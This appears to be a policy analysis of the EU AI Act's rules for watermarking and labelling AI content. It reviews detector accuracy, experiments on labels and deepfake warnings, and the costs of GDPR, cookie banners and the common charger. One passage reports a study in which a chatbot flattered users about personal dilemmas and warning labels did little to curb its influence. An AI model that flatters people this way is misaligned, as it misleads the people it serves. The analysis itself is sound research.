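|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues, mixed texts | 0 of 9,687 | 97% of fully AI-written texts |
| Nakajima and Mizuno, scientific abstracts | 1 of 5,000 | 20% to 94% of AI rewrites, depending on the model |
| Karr and colleagues, scholarly abstracts | 0 of 306 | 97% of new abstracts, 64% to 80% of polished ones |
| *Synthetic Sources*, mixed texts | 0 of 200 | 100% |

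Pangram can miss a lot of AI text, particularly when the ideas are human. Nakajima and Mizuno had each model reduce a human abstract to its main points and write it out again. Pangram missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta. New models are a problem for detectors trained on older ones. One of their own detectors, trained on Meta's earlier models, caught only 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites because the vocabulary had changed so much.

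A watermark doesn't have this problem, since the provider can mark a new model's text from the day of its release. But people can run an open model like Muse-Glimmer without a watermark, so the mark would often be missing from the text on which Pangram performs worst.

Requiring two detectors to agree can reduce false accusations. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran an open version of Pangram and another detector, Binoculars-Falcon, on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. Both flagged 5,278 pages, or 0.3%, almost exactly the number expected if their errors were unrelated. A watermark check could serve as the second detector, and its errors should be unrelated to Pangram's because it doesn't depend on style.

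General-purpose chatbots have also become good at detecting AI text. Desai and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon matched Pangram's 97% while flagging only one of the 9,687 human texts. Identifying the company behind a text had been one of the watermark's advantages, but Claude Opus 5.5 could name the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It did badly with smaller developers.

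In June, the Code's drafters judged detection without marks too immature to meet the Act's standards, so signatories may offer it only as an extra. That judgement already looks out of date for long texts written wholly by AI, but it still seems right for human work that AI has rewritten. Neither method can show who supplied the ideas in such work.

### Content credentials on images

A content credential, when present, is stronger evidence than a text watermark. The company signs it cryptographically, so software can verify the signature instead of calculating a probability. But the credential shows only that the company's system made or processed the file. The standard can also be hacked, as Edwards has documented on high-end phones.

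Credentials are also easy to lose by accident. Anthropic warns that converting a file, saving it again or taking a screenshot can remove them. No one seems to have measured well how often this happens when people share pictures, although the usefulness of credentials depends largely on that figure. If half of the images that still had credentials lost them at each of three stages of sharing, only one in eight would have them at the end.

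To limit the loss of credentials, the Code requires signatories to preserve existing ones, as far as technically feasible, when someone gives their system a file to alter. It only encourages signatories that run online platforms or search engines to preserve them. The Code also requires a watermark in images, which should survive a screenshot. But Anthropic's help page mentions only credentials for image files, so a screenshot of a chart made by Claude may well carry no mark.

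### Honest users and determined ones

Critics say the rules burden honest users, who leave the mark in and may have to explain it, and miss dishonest ones, who remove it. Edwards compares the rules to the "hopeless history" of compulsory labels on spam. Yet she expects text watermarks to remain reasonably effective in ordinary use, because most people who are neither criminals nor enthusiasts won't go looking for dubious software. She gives no data for either prediction.

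The critics' best evidence comes from Karr and colleagues. They had a model polish human-written abstracts to simulate permitted editing, and Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. After the researchers ran AI-written and AI-polished abstracts through software meant to defeat detectors, both tools flagged fewer than 4%. On these figures, someone who openly uses AI for editing is much more likely to be flagged than someone who uses such software to hide their AI use.

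However, the prompt asked for a rewrite that improved the prose and sounded more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. The experiment also did not measure how many people try to evade detection, only what happens when they do.

Many people who write with AI evidently don't disguise it. In the 2025 admissions round studied by Isley and colleagues, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants, although the programme banned AI and made applicants sign a declaration that they hadn't used it. If most applicants who used AI had disguised it well, the detector would have flagged far fewer. But the programme didn't screen essays with a detector, so applicants had little reason to take precautions.

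In 2026, NeurIPS, a major AI conference, used the commercial detector Pangram to screen every submission to one of its tracks. It rejected 178 papers, or 18.4%, without review, according to Nakajima and Mizuno. At the false-positive rate they measured on abstracts, Pangram would have wrongly flagged fewer than one of the roughly 970 submissions. The researchers submitting to the track presumably knew more than most people about how AI detection works, but many still submitted text that Pangram could recognise.

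Neither case involved a watermark, and behaviour could change once checks become routine. The evidence so far suggests that marks would catch a fair amount of casual misuse in education and publishing, but would do much less against organised fraud or political manipulation, where the people responsible have more to gain from a little extra effort to evade them. The AI Act's preamble emphasises these last two harms.

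### A test without a pass mark

*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) argues that watermarking rules encourage symbolic compliance. A company can improve its reputation by announcing a watermark, but making it robust and letting outsiders test it brings costs and risks. Without numerical thresholds, shared tests or independent audits, a regulator can't tell a robust watermark from a symbolic one.

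They illustrated the problem with five texts from one of Google's open models, marked with SynthID-Text. The detector recognised four of the originals, but none of the ten versions that another model had reworded or summarised. Five texts are far too few to estimate a detection rate, but the scores show how much the result depends on the threshold. One original passed with a score of 0.5201 when the cut-off was 0.52.

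The Code came out a year after the paper and addresses part of its criticism. Signatories must test their marks and give regulators their documentation and access to the detector on a reasoned request. But independent testing remains optional, and companies don't have to publish their results. The Code defines "effectiveness" by whether people can access and understand the detector's findings, and explicitly sets no quantitative measure for it.

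One reason to wait before setting numerical limits is that the methods are new. A limit based on today's technology could soon be too lax, or could push companies towards stronger marks that damage the writing. These concerns are a weaker reason for not publishing error rates. Nemecek and colleagues propose a shared set of tests with a public register of results, which would let users compare companies without requiring any of them to reveal its key.

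Anthropic's public explanations of its watermark give neither a false-positive rate nor a detection rate, so a university with access to the detector can't yet work out how many of its accusations would be false.

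## What do visible labels do to the people who see them?

Visible labels are quite effective at making people aware that AI made something. They also tend to make people believe the content slightly less, whether it is true or false, and have little effect on what people share. In one set of experiments, about half of the viewers still relied on a video after a clear warning that it was a deepfake.

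### Origin, truth and sharing

A label can tell people where content came from, keep them from being misled, or discourage them from passing it on. An accurate label about origin can still leave people misled, because origin doesn't determine whether content is true. For example, a newspaper may illustrate an accurate report about a flood with a generated picture, and someone else may post a real photograph of an old flood as though the flood happened yesterday.

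Suppose a feed contains 20 posts made by AI and 80 made by people, and 8 posts in each group are false. The AI posts are four times as likely to be false, so the label carries some information about truth. But a reader who rejects every labelled post and believes the rest avoids 8 falsehoods, rejects 12 true posts and still believes 8 false ones, even though every label is correct.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes labels about process, such as "AI-generated", from labels about harm, such as "misleading". The EU requires a process label, although lawmakers wanted it partly to prevent harm. This mismatch between the label and its purpose is smaller for deepfakes than for text, because a deepfake by definition falsely appears authentic.

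### True headlines with an AI label

For *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed 4,976 people in the United States and Britain news headlines, half of which were true. In the first of two experiments, an AI label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 points for a label saying the headline was false. The AI label lowered ratings about as much for true headlines as for false ones, and did so similarly when the researchers put it on headlines written by people.

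The second experiment suggested that this was because people assume "AI-generated" means no human was involved. The label lowered ratings only when participants got no explanation, or read that AI had chosen the topic and written everything. It had no measurable effect on participants who read that a journalist had written the article and AI had only improved its style, or that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources.

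Under the EU rules, that assumption should usually be roughly correct for text, because properly edited articles are exempt and compulsory labels should mostly appear on text nobody has checked. The problem Altay and Gilardi found is more likely to affect careful publishers who label edited articles voluntarily.

In most later experiments with images, labels reduced belief in true and false claims alike. In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the EU and the United States. Each post combined a human-made or AI-made image with a true or false claim. Labels lowered belief in false claims shown with AI images, as intended, but also in true claims shown with them. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the same pattern among 11,044 people who judged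 political news posts.

Two other studies found something different. In *It Works When It Works*, labels on political images changed where people thought the images came from but not whether they thought the content was true. The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which AI labels made false science posts more credible and true ones less so. If labels generally had that effect, a labelling rule would make people worse at telling true posts from false ones. But the experiment was fairly small, and its result for false posts contradicts several larger experiments, so it shouldn't count for much unless others can repeat it.

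### Stronger wording

Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments in late 2023 with a total of 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had already found misleading. Some posts had a label under the image and others did not. Participants said whether they would share the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's claim.

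The table gives the fall in belief in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| Label | Experiment | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | First | −0.14 |
| "False" | First | −0.23 |
| "Manipulated" | First | −0.27 |
| AI-generated and could mislead | Second | −0.34 |

If answers follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.14 moves a typical viewer from the 50th percentile to about the 44th, and a fall of 0.34 to about the 37th. Both effects are modest, and the difference between the "AI-generated" and "False" labels could be due to chance.

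The plain AI label had even less effect on sharing. It lowered people's stated willingness to share by 0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The other three labels in the first experiment did reduce willingness to share. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that the plain label's weak effect could be a good result if a label is only supposed to inform people, since most AI-made content is harmless and there is no reason to discourage sharing it.

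Wording mattered less in Germany. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed Instagram-style posts to 877 German Instagram users in April 2025 and asked whether the events in them had really happened. The label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations, and "Misleading" lowered it by 0.28. The German participants may have known more about AI than Americans did in 2023, or may have treated any label as a warning.

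None of the experiments described here tested a label with only the letters "AI", which is all that the EU's Code calls for. Stronger wording would have to come from platforms or fact-checkers, because an advertiser is unlikely to describe its own deepfake as misleading.

### Arguments persuade regardless of the author

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether a label makes an AI-written argument less persuasive. They had GPT-4o write messages in favour of four policies that few Americans have firm views on, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and corrected any factual errors. They then showed one message to each of 1,601 Americans. A third of the participants read that an expert AI model had written it, a third read that a human policy expert had, and a third saw no label.

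The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Support differed by only 0.11 points between people who saw the AI label and people who saw no label, with a margin of error of just under 2 points, so the label could have removed at most about a fifth of the persuasive effect. The label also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. About 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, so ignoring the label doesn't explain these results.

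The participants may have been behaving sensibly, although critics of labelling could cite this result as a failure. A good argument for paying student athletes is equally good whoever wrote it, and these messages were factually correct. A video of a politician taking a bribe, however, matters only if a camera recorded it, so an AI label ought to change people's minds about a supposed recording much more than about an argument. The experiment still shows that labels won't do much to protect people from mass-produced political persuasion, at least when the arguments sound reasonable.

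A notice in a chat window seems to have equally little effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. A basic notice that it was an AI made no measurable difference, presumably because most of them already knew. Warnings about the flattery lowered trust in the chatbot by up to 0.18 standard deviations but had little effect on how far people accepted its advice.

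### Deepfakes that viewers know are fake

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports the most relevant test for the EU's deepfake rule. The researchers made their own deepfakes, so nobody could have seen them before. One shows a fictional local official admitting to taking a bribe, and the other shows a fictional vegan influencer admitting to eating meat. Some viewers first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". In the bribery experiments, a comparison group saw a version in which background noise hid the confession.

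The table shows how many viewers thought the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Experiment | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, with warning | Confession hidden by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery, 175 people | Not tested | 53% | 12% |
| Bribery, 275 people | 86% | 47% | 10% |
| Eating meat, 223 people | 88% | 56% | Not tested |

In the second bribery experiment, the warning removed about half of the video's influence. Some of the remaining influence was on viewers who believed the warning. In each experiment, between 45% and 54% of viewers who had read a warning and said they believed the video was fake still used it to conclude that the person was guilty.

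The groups were small, with only 34 to 75 people seeing a deepfake after the specific warning. The story was also fictional, so participants might reasonably have supposed that the confession was there for a reason, which Clark and Lewandowsky accept they can't rule out. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments, with 1,250 people each, but also used a fictional story, in which a fake witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. A warning again reduced the video's influence without removing it.

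*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes another study, which found that deepfakes reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected the videos were fake, and that fact-checks did not fully restore it. The fictional setting is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

Warnings can also discredit real recordings. When Clark and Lewandowsky put the deepfake warning on a genuine recording of the bribery confession, the share of viewers who relied on it fell from 90% to 66%, so a false label could help a guilty politician quite a lot. In the other story, the share fell only from 83% to 79%.

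Real labels probably have less effect than these warnings. Spearing and colleagues showed theirs alone on the screen for at least five seconds, while a label in a social media feed may be a small icon in a corner. Halving the influence of a harmful deepfake would still be a considerable benefit, but only if the deepfake is labelled.

### How many deepfakes get a label

The best field data come from *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The researchers collected 10,722 posts, mostly by searching for sensitive topics and terms related to AI, and had experts examine 500 of them. Only 33% of the deepfakes the experts found on sensitive topics carried a label from the platform. The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

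The researchers also uploaded content from ten popular AI tools with its standard machine-readable marks intact. The platforms put visible labels on 61% of these uploads and commonly removed the marks afterwards. Triggering these labels may be the most useful thing that marks on images and video do, since private users don't have to label their deepfakes.

There is much less field evidence on how people react. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two 2026 studies reporting that engagement can fall when a post has an AI label, and note that this could discourage people from disclosing. If so, the survey experiments may understate the effect on behaviour. There seem to be no published measurements of how China's compulsory labels have affected readers' beliefs or sharing.

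### Does unlabelled content gain credibility?

When some posts carry a warning, people may assume that the others are fine. Psychologists first found this "implied truth effect" with fact-checking labels. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), it persisted even when researchers explained the labelling policy to participants. The evidence that AI labels have the same effect is mixed.

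| Study | Material | Effect on content without a label |
|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi | News headlines | No significant effect |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | Posts with images | False claims with human-made images became more credible |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Instagram-style posts | Slightly more credible |
| *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* | Political news posts | Seemed more authentic |
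| *It Works When It Works* | Political images | Close to zero overall |

*It Works When It Works* may explain the disagreement. Labels on some images suggested that the unlabelled ones were real, but they also made people more suspicious of images in general, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The balance between them could easily differ from study to study.

In an experiment by Pawelczyk and colleagues, a process label lowered belief in an AI-made image by 0.091 on a scale from 0 to 1. As a side effect, the presence of labels raised belief in unlabelled images by 0.019, about a fifth as much. Part of that increase was justified, because half of the images in the experiment were genuine photographs, and belief in those rose by 0.024. Belief in unlabelled AI images rose by only 0.011, which could be chance.

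If belief in every unlabelled false post rises by 0.019, though, labels must cover at least 17% of false posts to lower total belief in them. Given the uncertainty about the side effect, that threshold could be from about 6% to 25%. At the 33% coverage in the platform audit, labels would reduce overall belief in deepfakes. But false posts also include old photographs with misleading captions, which correctly get no AI label. If deepfakes made up less than about half of all false posts, labels at that coverage could increase total belief in falsehoods. This is a rough calculation based on one experiment, but it shows why a labelling rule with poor coverage could be worse than no rule.

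### The price of honesty

People who disclose that they used AI are also trusted less. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosure consistently reduced trust, even when people already suspected that AI was involved. It also describes a study in which 565 people rated identical paintings as less beautiful and less meaningful when they thought AI had made them.

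The loss of trust depends on the setting. In an experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people, readers trusted a supposedly AI-written profile less only if they thought the set mixed human and AI profiles. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* calls this the "Replicant Effect". Readers in Europe will nearly always see a mixture, so deployers who label AI content honestly should expect readers to trust it less.

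Some of this is legitimate, because a buyer who values human work is entitled to think less of a machine-made painting, even if it looks the same. But a voluntary system puts businesses that disclose at a disadvantage to those that stay silent. A legal duty binds their competitors too, but it helps only as far as authorities can catch violators. A business that ignores it also gains a larger advantage when its rivals comply.

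### Does compulsory disclosure ever work?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the best-known general case against disclosure rules in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). Lawmakers like disclosure because it seems cheap and leaves people free to choose. But it works only if lawmakers pick the right information, companies present it properly, and people notice, understand and use it. If each of these five steps independently succeeded 80% of the time, disclosure would help only about a third of people. Each new notice also competes for attention with existing ones.

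Software licences show how badly disclosure can fail. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two in every thousand retail shoppers opened the licence agreement. A licence is a contract rather than a warning, but much compulsory disclosure is also a long document that appears when people are trying to do something else.

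Food labels have done better. Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues (2019) combined 60 studies of compulsory and voluntary food labelling in *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices*. Labels cut people's energy intake by 6.6%. Manufacturers also changed their recipes, which helps even customers who never read the label. The amount of artificial trans fat in products fell by 64%, although only three studies measured this.

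AI labels resemble food labels more than software licences, because they are short and people see them along with the content. But a calorie count gives dieters information they directly want, whereas an "AI" label doesn't show whether a claim is true. The labels therefore have only small effects on belief, and they affect belief in true claims as well as false ones.

For published text, the rule could also work the way trans fat labels did. A publisher that fears losing readers' trust can avoid the label by having an editor check the article and taking responsibility for it. Readers then get better articles without seeing a label, but only if the editor checks carefully. An authority will find it hard to tell a careful check from a quick glance.

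Deepfakes are a harder case because some work only if they are unlabelled, which is rarely true of food. An advertiser can comply by adding a label or using real footage, and has a business to lose if it does neither. Someone who makes a deepfake to swing an election or commit fraud needs viewers to think it is real, and can post it from an anonymous account.

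## What have EU technology mandates done to the cost and choice of products?

Three earlier EU rules resemble the AI marking duty more closely than food labels do. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) changed how companies design software, the cookie consent rule put a notice in front of nearly everyone who uses the web, and the common charger rule prescribed a physical part. The GDPR probably reduced investment in young companies and the supply of new apps, and it improved privacy somewhat. Cookie banners take up users' time for a benefit that a browser setting could provide with less effort. The charger rule seems to have cost little so far, but even the Commission expected only modest savings.

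### Why the GDPR is hard to judge

The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018. It aims to give people more control over their personal data and to replace differing national laws with a single law. Companies need a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data. They must collect only the data they need, build data protection into their products and report breaches to the regulator within 72 hours. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

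Economists often can't measure the GDPR's effect by comparing companies under the law with similar companies outside it, as Johnson (2023) explains in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, a review of the literature. The GDPR covers foreign companies that serve people in the EU, and some of those companies apply the same standards to all their customers. If the law changes the comparison group too, the study will usually underestimate the law's effect. A study that only compares outcomes before and after the law will attribute other changes in 2018 to it.

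### The apps that left Google Play

The most alarming estimate comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the GDPR took effect, and about a third of all apps were gone within about a year. The number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

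*The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (Kollnig and Binns, 2022) offers another explanation for the departures. Google had begun its first large purge of outdated and low-quality apps at about the same time. Its store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in March, about two months before the GDPR applied, which looks more like Google deleting apps than thousands of developers withdrawing them on the same day. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no comparable drop.

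Janßen and colleagues point out that apps asking for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to contacts or location, were more likely to leave the store. Within a quarter, 29.7% of them left, compared with 15.6% of other apps. But Google was also removing apps that took sensitive data without a privacy policy, which could have produced the same pattern. Comparing countries doesn't isolate the GDPR's effect either. In the year after it took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers left the store, and the figures for six distant countries, including Japan and India, ranged from 37.7% to 50%.

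The apps that left accounted for only about 3.3% of usage, and most of the estimated harm comes from apps that nobody launched. The number of new apps roughly halved on Apple's store too, which Google's purge can't explain. The missing apps seem to have been about as good as the ones that appeared, since the number of new apps reaching 100,000 installations fell 40%.

From this, Janßen and colleagues calculate that consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay, would eventually fall by 32%. The result depends on how easily one app can replace another, which they estimate at 0.36 on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly, in which case users would lose nothing). If the number of apps falls to 52.8% of its former level, the remaining value is roughly 0.528^(1 − 0.36), or 66%, so users lose about a third.

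The calculation attributes the whole fall in new apps to the GDPR, which is hard to believe. Europe provided less than 18% of Google Play's revenue, according to Kollnig and Binns, so the law would have had to halve the worldwide supply of new apps through a fairly small part of the market. When Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers, one in eleven had decided against launching a finished app because of the law. The survey missed developers who had given up entirely, but one in eleven is still far less than half. If the law reduced the number of apps by 10%, the same formula would give a loss of about 7%, which would still be substantial.

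### Fewer venture deals

The evidence on investment is better because it has a comparison group. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the US after the GDPR took effect. The fall was about 31% for companies that relied heavily on data and 34% for early-stage deals. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results.

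If investors moved money from Europe to America, the gap would overstate Europe's loss. Suppose each side had 100 deals and investors moved 13 of Europe's to America. Europe would have lost 13% of its deals, but its total of 87 would be 23% below America's 113. The result for the rest of the world is similar, so this shift is less likely to explain the whole gap.

The effect was also larger in the first six months than in the next six, so part of it may have been a pause while investors waited to see how authorities would apply the law. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) used data to the end of 2019. It found that, in the industries most exposed to the law, the number of European funding rounds with American investors and no EU ones fell by 19.2% in relative terms. Neither study shows whether investment later recovered.

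Other researchers have studied established companies and websites. The first three figures in the table come from studies summarised in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and the last two come from *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024), which covers 6,387 websites.

| Outcome | Change attributed to the GDPR |
|---|---|
| Profits of technology companies | −2.1% |
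| Data that EU companies store, relative to US companies | −26% |
| Data that EU companies process, relative to US companies | −15% |
| Weekly website visits after 3 months | −4.88% |
| Weekly website visits after 18 months | −10.02% |

Small companies bore a disproportionate share of the loss in profits, and the smallest websites lost the most visits. But nearly a quarter of the websites eventually gained. The fall in stored data is partly an intended effect, because the law requires companies to keep less data.

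### What people got from the GDPR

The best evidence of a privacy benefit concerns trackers, software that records what people do on websites. Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, followed 294 publishers for 32 months. Tracking increased everywhere, but less in the EU. Each EU publisher had about four fewer trackers (14.79%) than it would have had without the GDPR. The law was most effective against trackers that collect and share personal data, and had little effect on advertising trackers. The comparison group also had to follow the GDPR for its European visitors, so the true effect could be somewhat larger.

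Other results are less encouraging. Johnson's review describes studies in which websites reduced their use of outside vendors only briefly. *Before and after GDPR* (Kollnig, Binns and colleagues, 2021) examined nearly two million Android apps and found little change in tracking.

*Cybersecurity* (2025), by the French data protection authority CNIL, estimates that the GDPR has prevented between €585 million and €1.4 billion in losses from identity theft in the EU since 2018, or roughly 20 to 45 cents per resident per year. The estimate is based on research showing that identity theft falls by between 2.5% and 6.1% when companies have to tell people about data breaches. CNIL enforces the GDPR in France, so it has an interest in the result, but the estimate covers only one provision and one type of crime.

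*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, found that researchers had mostly measured the law's economic effects and had done less to test whether it met its objectives. Nobody has a good estimate of how much people value having four fewer trackers or being able to delete their data. The costs look real, although the largest estimates are probably too high. Whether the costs exceed the benefits depends heavily on how much someone values privacy.

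### Cookie banners

A separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires websites to get consent before storing most cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a visitor. The GDPR sets the standard for valid consent. The requirement is meant to let people decide who tracks them, and it usually results in a banner on each new site.

In *Designing Consent*, Lin (2026) tested how people respond to cookie banners. American volunteers installed a browser extension that showed them randomly chosen banner designs on the sites they visited and carried out their choices where it could. Over a week of normal browsing, people accepted all cookies 61% of the time when the banner presented every option equally. Hiding the "reject" button behind an extra click reduced refusals by 9.4 percentage points. Changing the order or colour of the buttons had little effect.

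Participants spent 7.34 seconds on a banner on average, and visited 54 different sites in a week. If every site had a banner, they would spend about 6.6 minutes a week on banners, or $4 worth of time at the average American wage. This is probably an overestimate for an ordinary week, because many sites remember a visitor's choice. If people met a new banner on only a third of those sites, that time would be worth about $1.30.

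Lin then estimated how much people would gain under other rules. Replacing the usual American banners with the best possible design would be worth $0.60 per person per week. A single choice in the browser that every site had to respect would be worth another $3.70 compared with the best banner whose default people understood correctly. People care somewhat about having the choice, but they lose far more from having to make it repeatedly.

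The best banner in Lin's model also treats closing it as acceptance, since most people accept anyway. The GDPR doesn't allow this because inactivity can't count as consent. And 52.2% of the participants wrongly believed that closing a banner meant refusing cookies, although most American sites treat it as acceptance.

This evidence is stronger than that from the GDPR studies because the experiment assigned the banners at random. Its participants were American, but a follow-up survey found similar attitudes in Europe. The estimates leave out effects on other people, such as when a company uses one person's data to make guesses about someone else.

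In November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to fix the problem in the data part of the Digital Omnibus. According to CADE's *EU cookie compliance faces pressure as regulators tighten scrutiny and reform stalls*, the changes would let people refuse cookies with one click and make sites wait six months before asking again. The proposal also included a consent signal that a browser could send automatically. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says a similar signal in the United States, the Global Privacy Control, already works on at least 385,000 websites.

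In June 2026, the Council, which represents the member states, removed the browser signal from its draft. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that the removal followed intense industry lobbying in which Google played a central role. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026). Under that position, websites must wait four months after a refusal before asking again, and some advertising functions, such as limiting how often a person sees the same advertisement, don't need consent (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*.

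If Lin's estimates are roughly right, the Council removed the most valuable part of the reform. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains such outcomes by arguing that companies lobby against costs that appear in their accounts, while nobody lobbies for benefits that go unrecorded. A few minutes saved each week by hundreds of millions of people is one such benefit. The EU can therefore take many years to replace a rule that works badly, even when a better version exists.

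### The common charger

Since 28 December 2024, phones, tablets, headphones, cameras and similar devices that charge by cable have needed a USB-C port to go on sale in the EU. Laptops followed in April 2026. Shops must also let people buy a device without a charger. The EU wanted to reduce waste and spare people the expense of incompatible chargers.

The Commission forecast that consumers would save €250 million a year and that annual electronic waste from chargers, about 11,000 tonnes, would fall by almost 1,000 tonnes. That is about 56 cents and 2 grams per resident each year. There seems to be no published measurement of either reduction since the rule took effect.

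Apple made the most visible change early, replacing its Lightning port with USB-C worldwide on the iPhone 15 in September 2023. At the end of 2024 it stopped selling the iPhone 14 and the iPhone SE, its cheapest model, in most of the EU. Buyers there lost the SE about two months before Apple replaced it everywhere. Some people also had to buy new cables. These are small losses, and many iPhone owners like charging everything with one cable.

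Apple objected mainly that requiring one type of connector would discourage companies from inventing a better one. In 2009, under pressure from the Commission, phone makers made a voluntary agreement to standardise on micro-USB, an older and clumsier connector. If the agreement had been law, manufacturers might have had less reason to develop USB-C, which appeared in 2014. The Commission can now update the required standard, and devices that charge only wirelessly don't need the port. But a company with a better connector would have to persuade the Commission to update the standard before using that connector as the only port on a phone sold in Europe.

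This possible cost could outweigh the savings. Suppose, for illustration, that a better connector would be worth €5 a year to each of the EU's 450 million residents. Delaying it by one year would cost €2.25 billion, as much as nine years of the forecast savings. The absence of visible harm since 2024 is only weak evidence against Apple's argument, because nobody can observe a connector that no one developed. But no company has yet shown a clearly better connector that the rule is keeping off the market.

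### Is regulation why Europe is behind in technology?

Critics of EU regulation often point out that most of the world's largest technology companies are American or Chinese. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, argued in his 2024 report for the Commission, *The Future of European Competitiveness*, that regulation is part of the reason. He counted about 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. Complying with these laws costs small companies more relative to their size, and restrictions on storing and processing data make it harder to assemble the large datasets that AI developers need.

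Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, disagrees in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). She attributes the gap to a fragmented European market, weak capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws that discourage risk, and less success in attracting talented people from abroad. The GDPR can't explain why Europe had no equivalents of Google, Amazon and Facebook, because those companies were dominant well before it applied.

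The two disagree less than this suggests, because Draghi also blames fragmentation and a shortage of capital. The investment studies give a rough idea of how much each factor matters. According to Draghi's report, the EU accounts for 5% of global venture capital fundraising, compared with 52% for the United States. If the GDPR had permanently reduced European investment by the full 26%, removing that effect would raise the EU's share to only about 7%. This comparison mixes numbers of deals with amounts of money, but the gap is too large for a more precise calculation to change the conclusion.

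Bradford is therefore probably right that regulation explains little of the gap. But a rule that cut new technology investment in Europe by a quarter would do a lot of harm even if Europe would have lagged behind without it, and companies that don't get funded today can't become large ones in ten years.

The Commission has accepted part of Draghi's criticism. It presents the Digital Omnibus as a way to save businesses €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). That is about €11 per EU resident, which suggests the paperwork the Commission expects to remove is a small part of the problem. Investors' caution is harder than paperwork to reduce with an amending law.

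### Nobody costed the marking duty

The Commission published an impact assessment with its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal would have required disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes, but not machine-readable marks in generated content. Lawmakers added the marking requirement in later negotiations, after ChatGPT had appeared, so the assessment couldn't have included its cost. The Act requires providers to take "the costs of implementation" into account, but leaves each company and authority to decide what is too expensive.

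There still seem to be no public estimates of the total cost. Running the watermark is cheap. Anthropic says that the watermark needs no extra tokens and that a marked model costs the same to run and to use. If costs rose in line with the 0.57% slowdown in Google's test, a company spending €1 billion a year to generate text would pay €5.7 million more.

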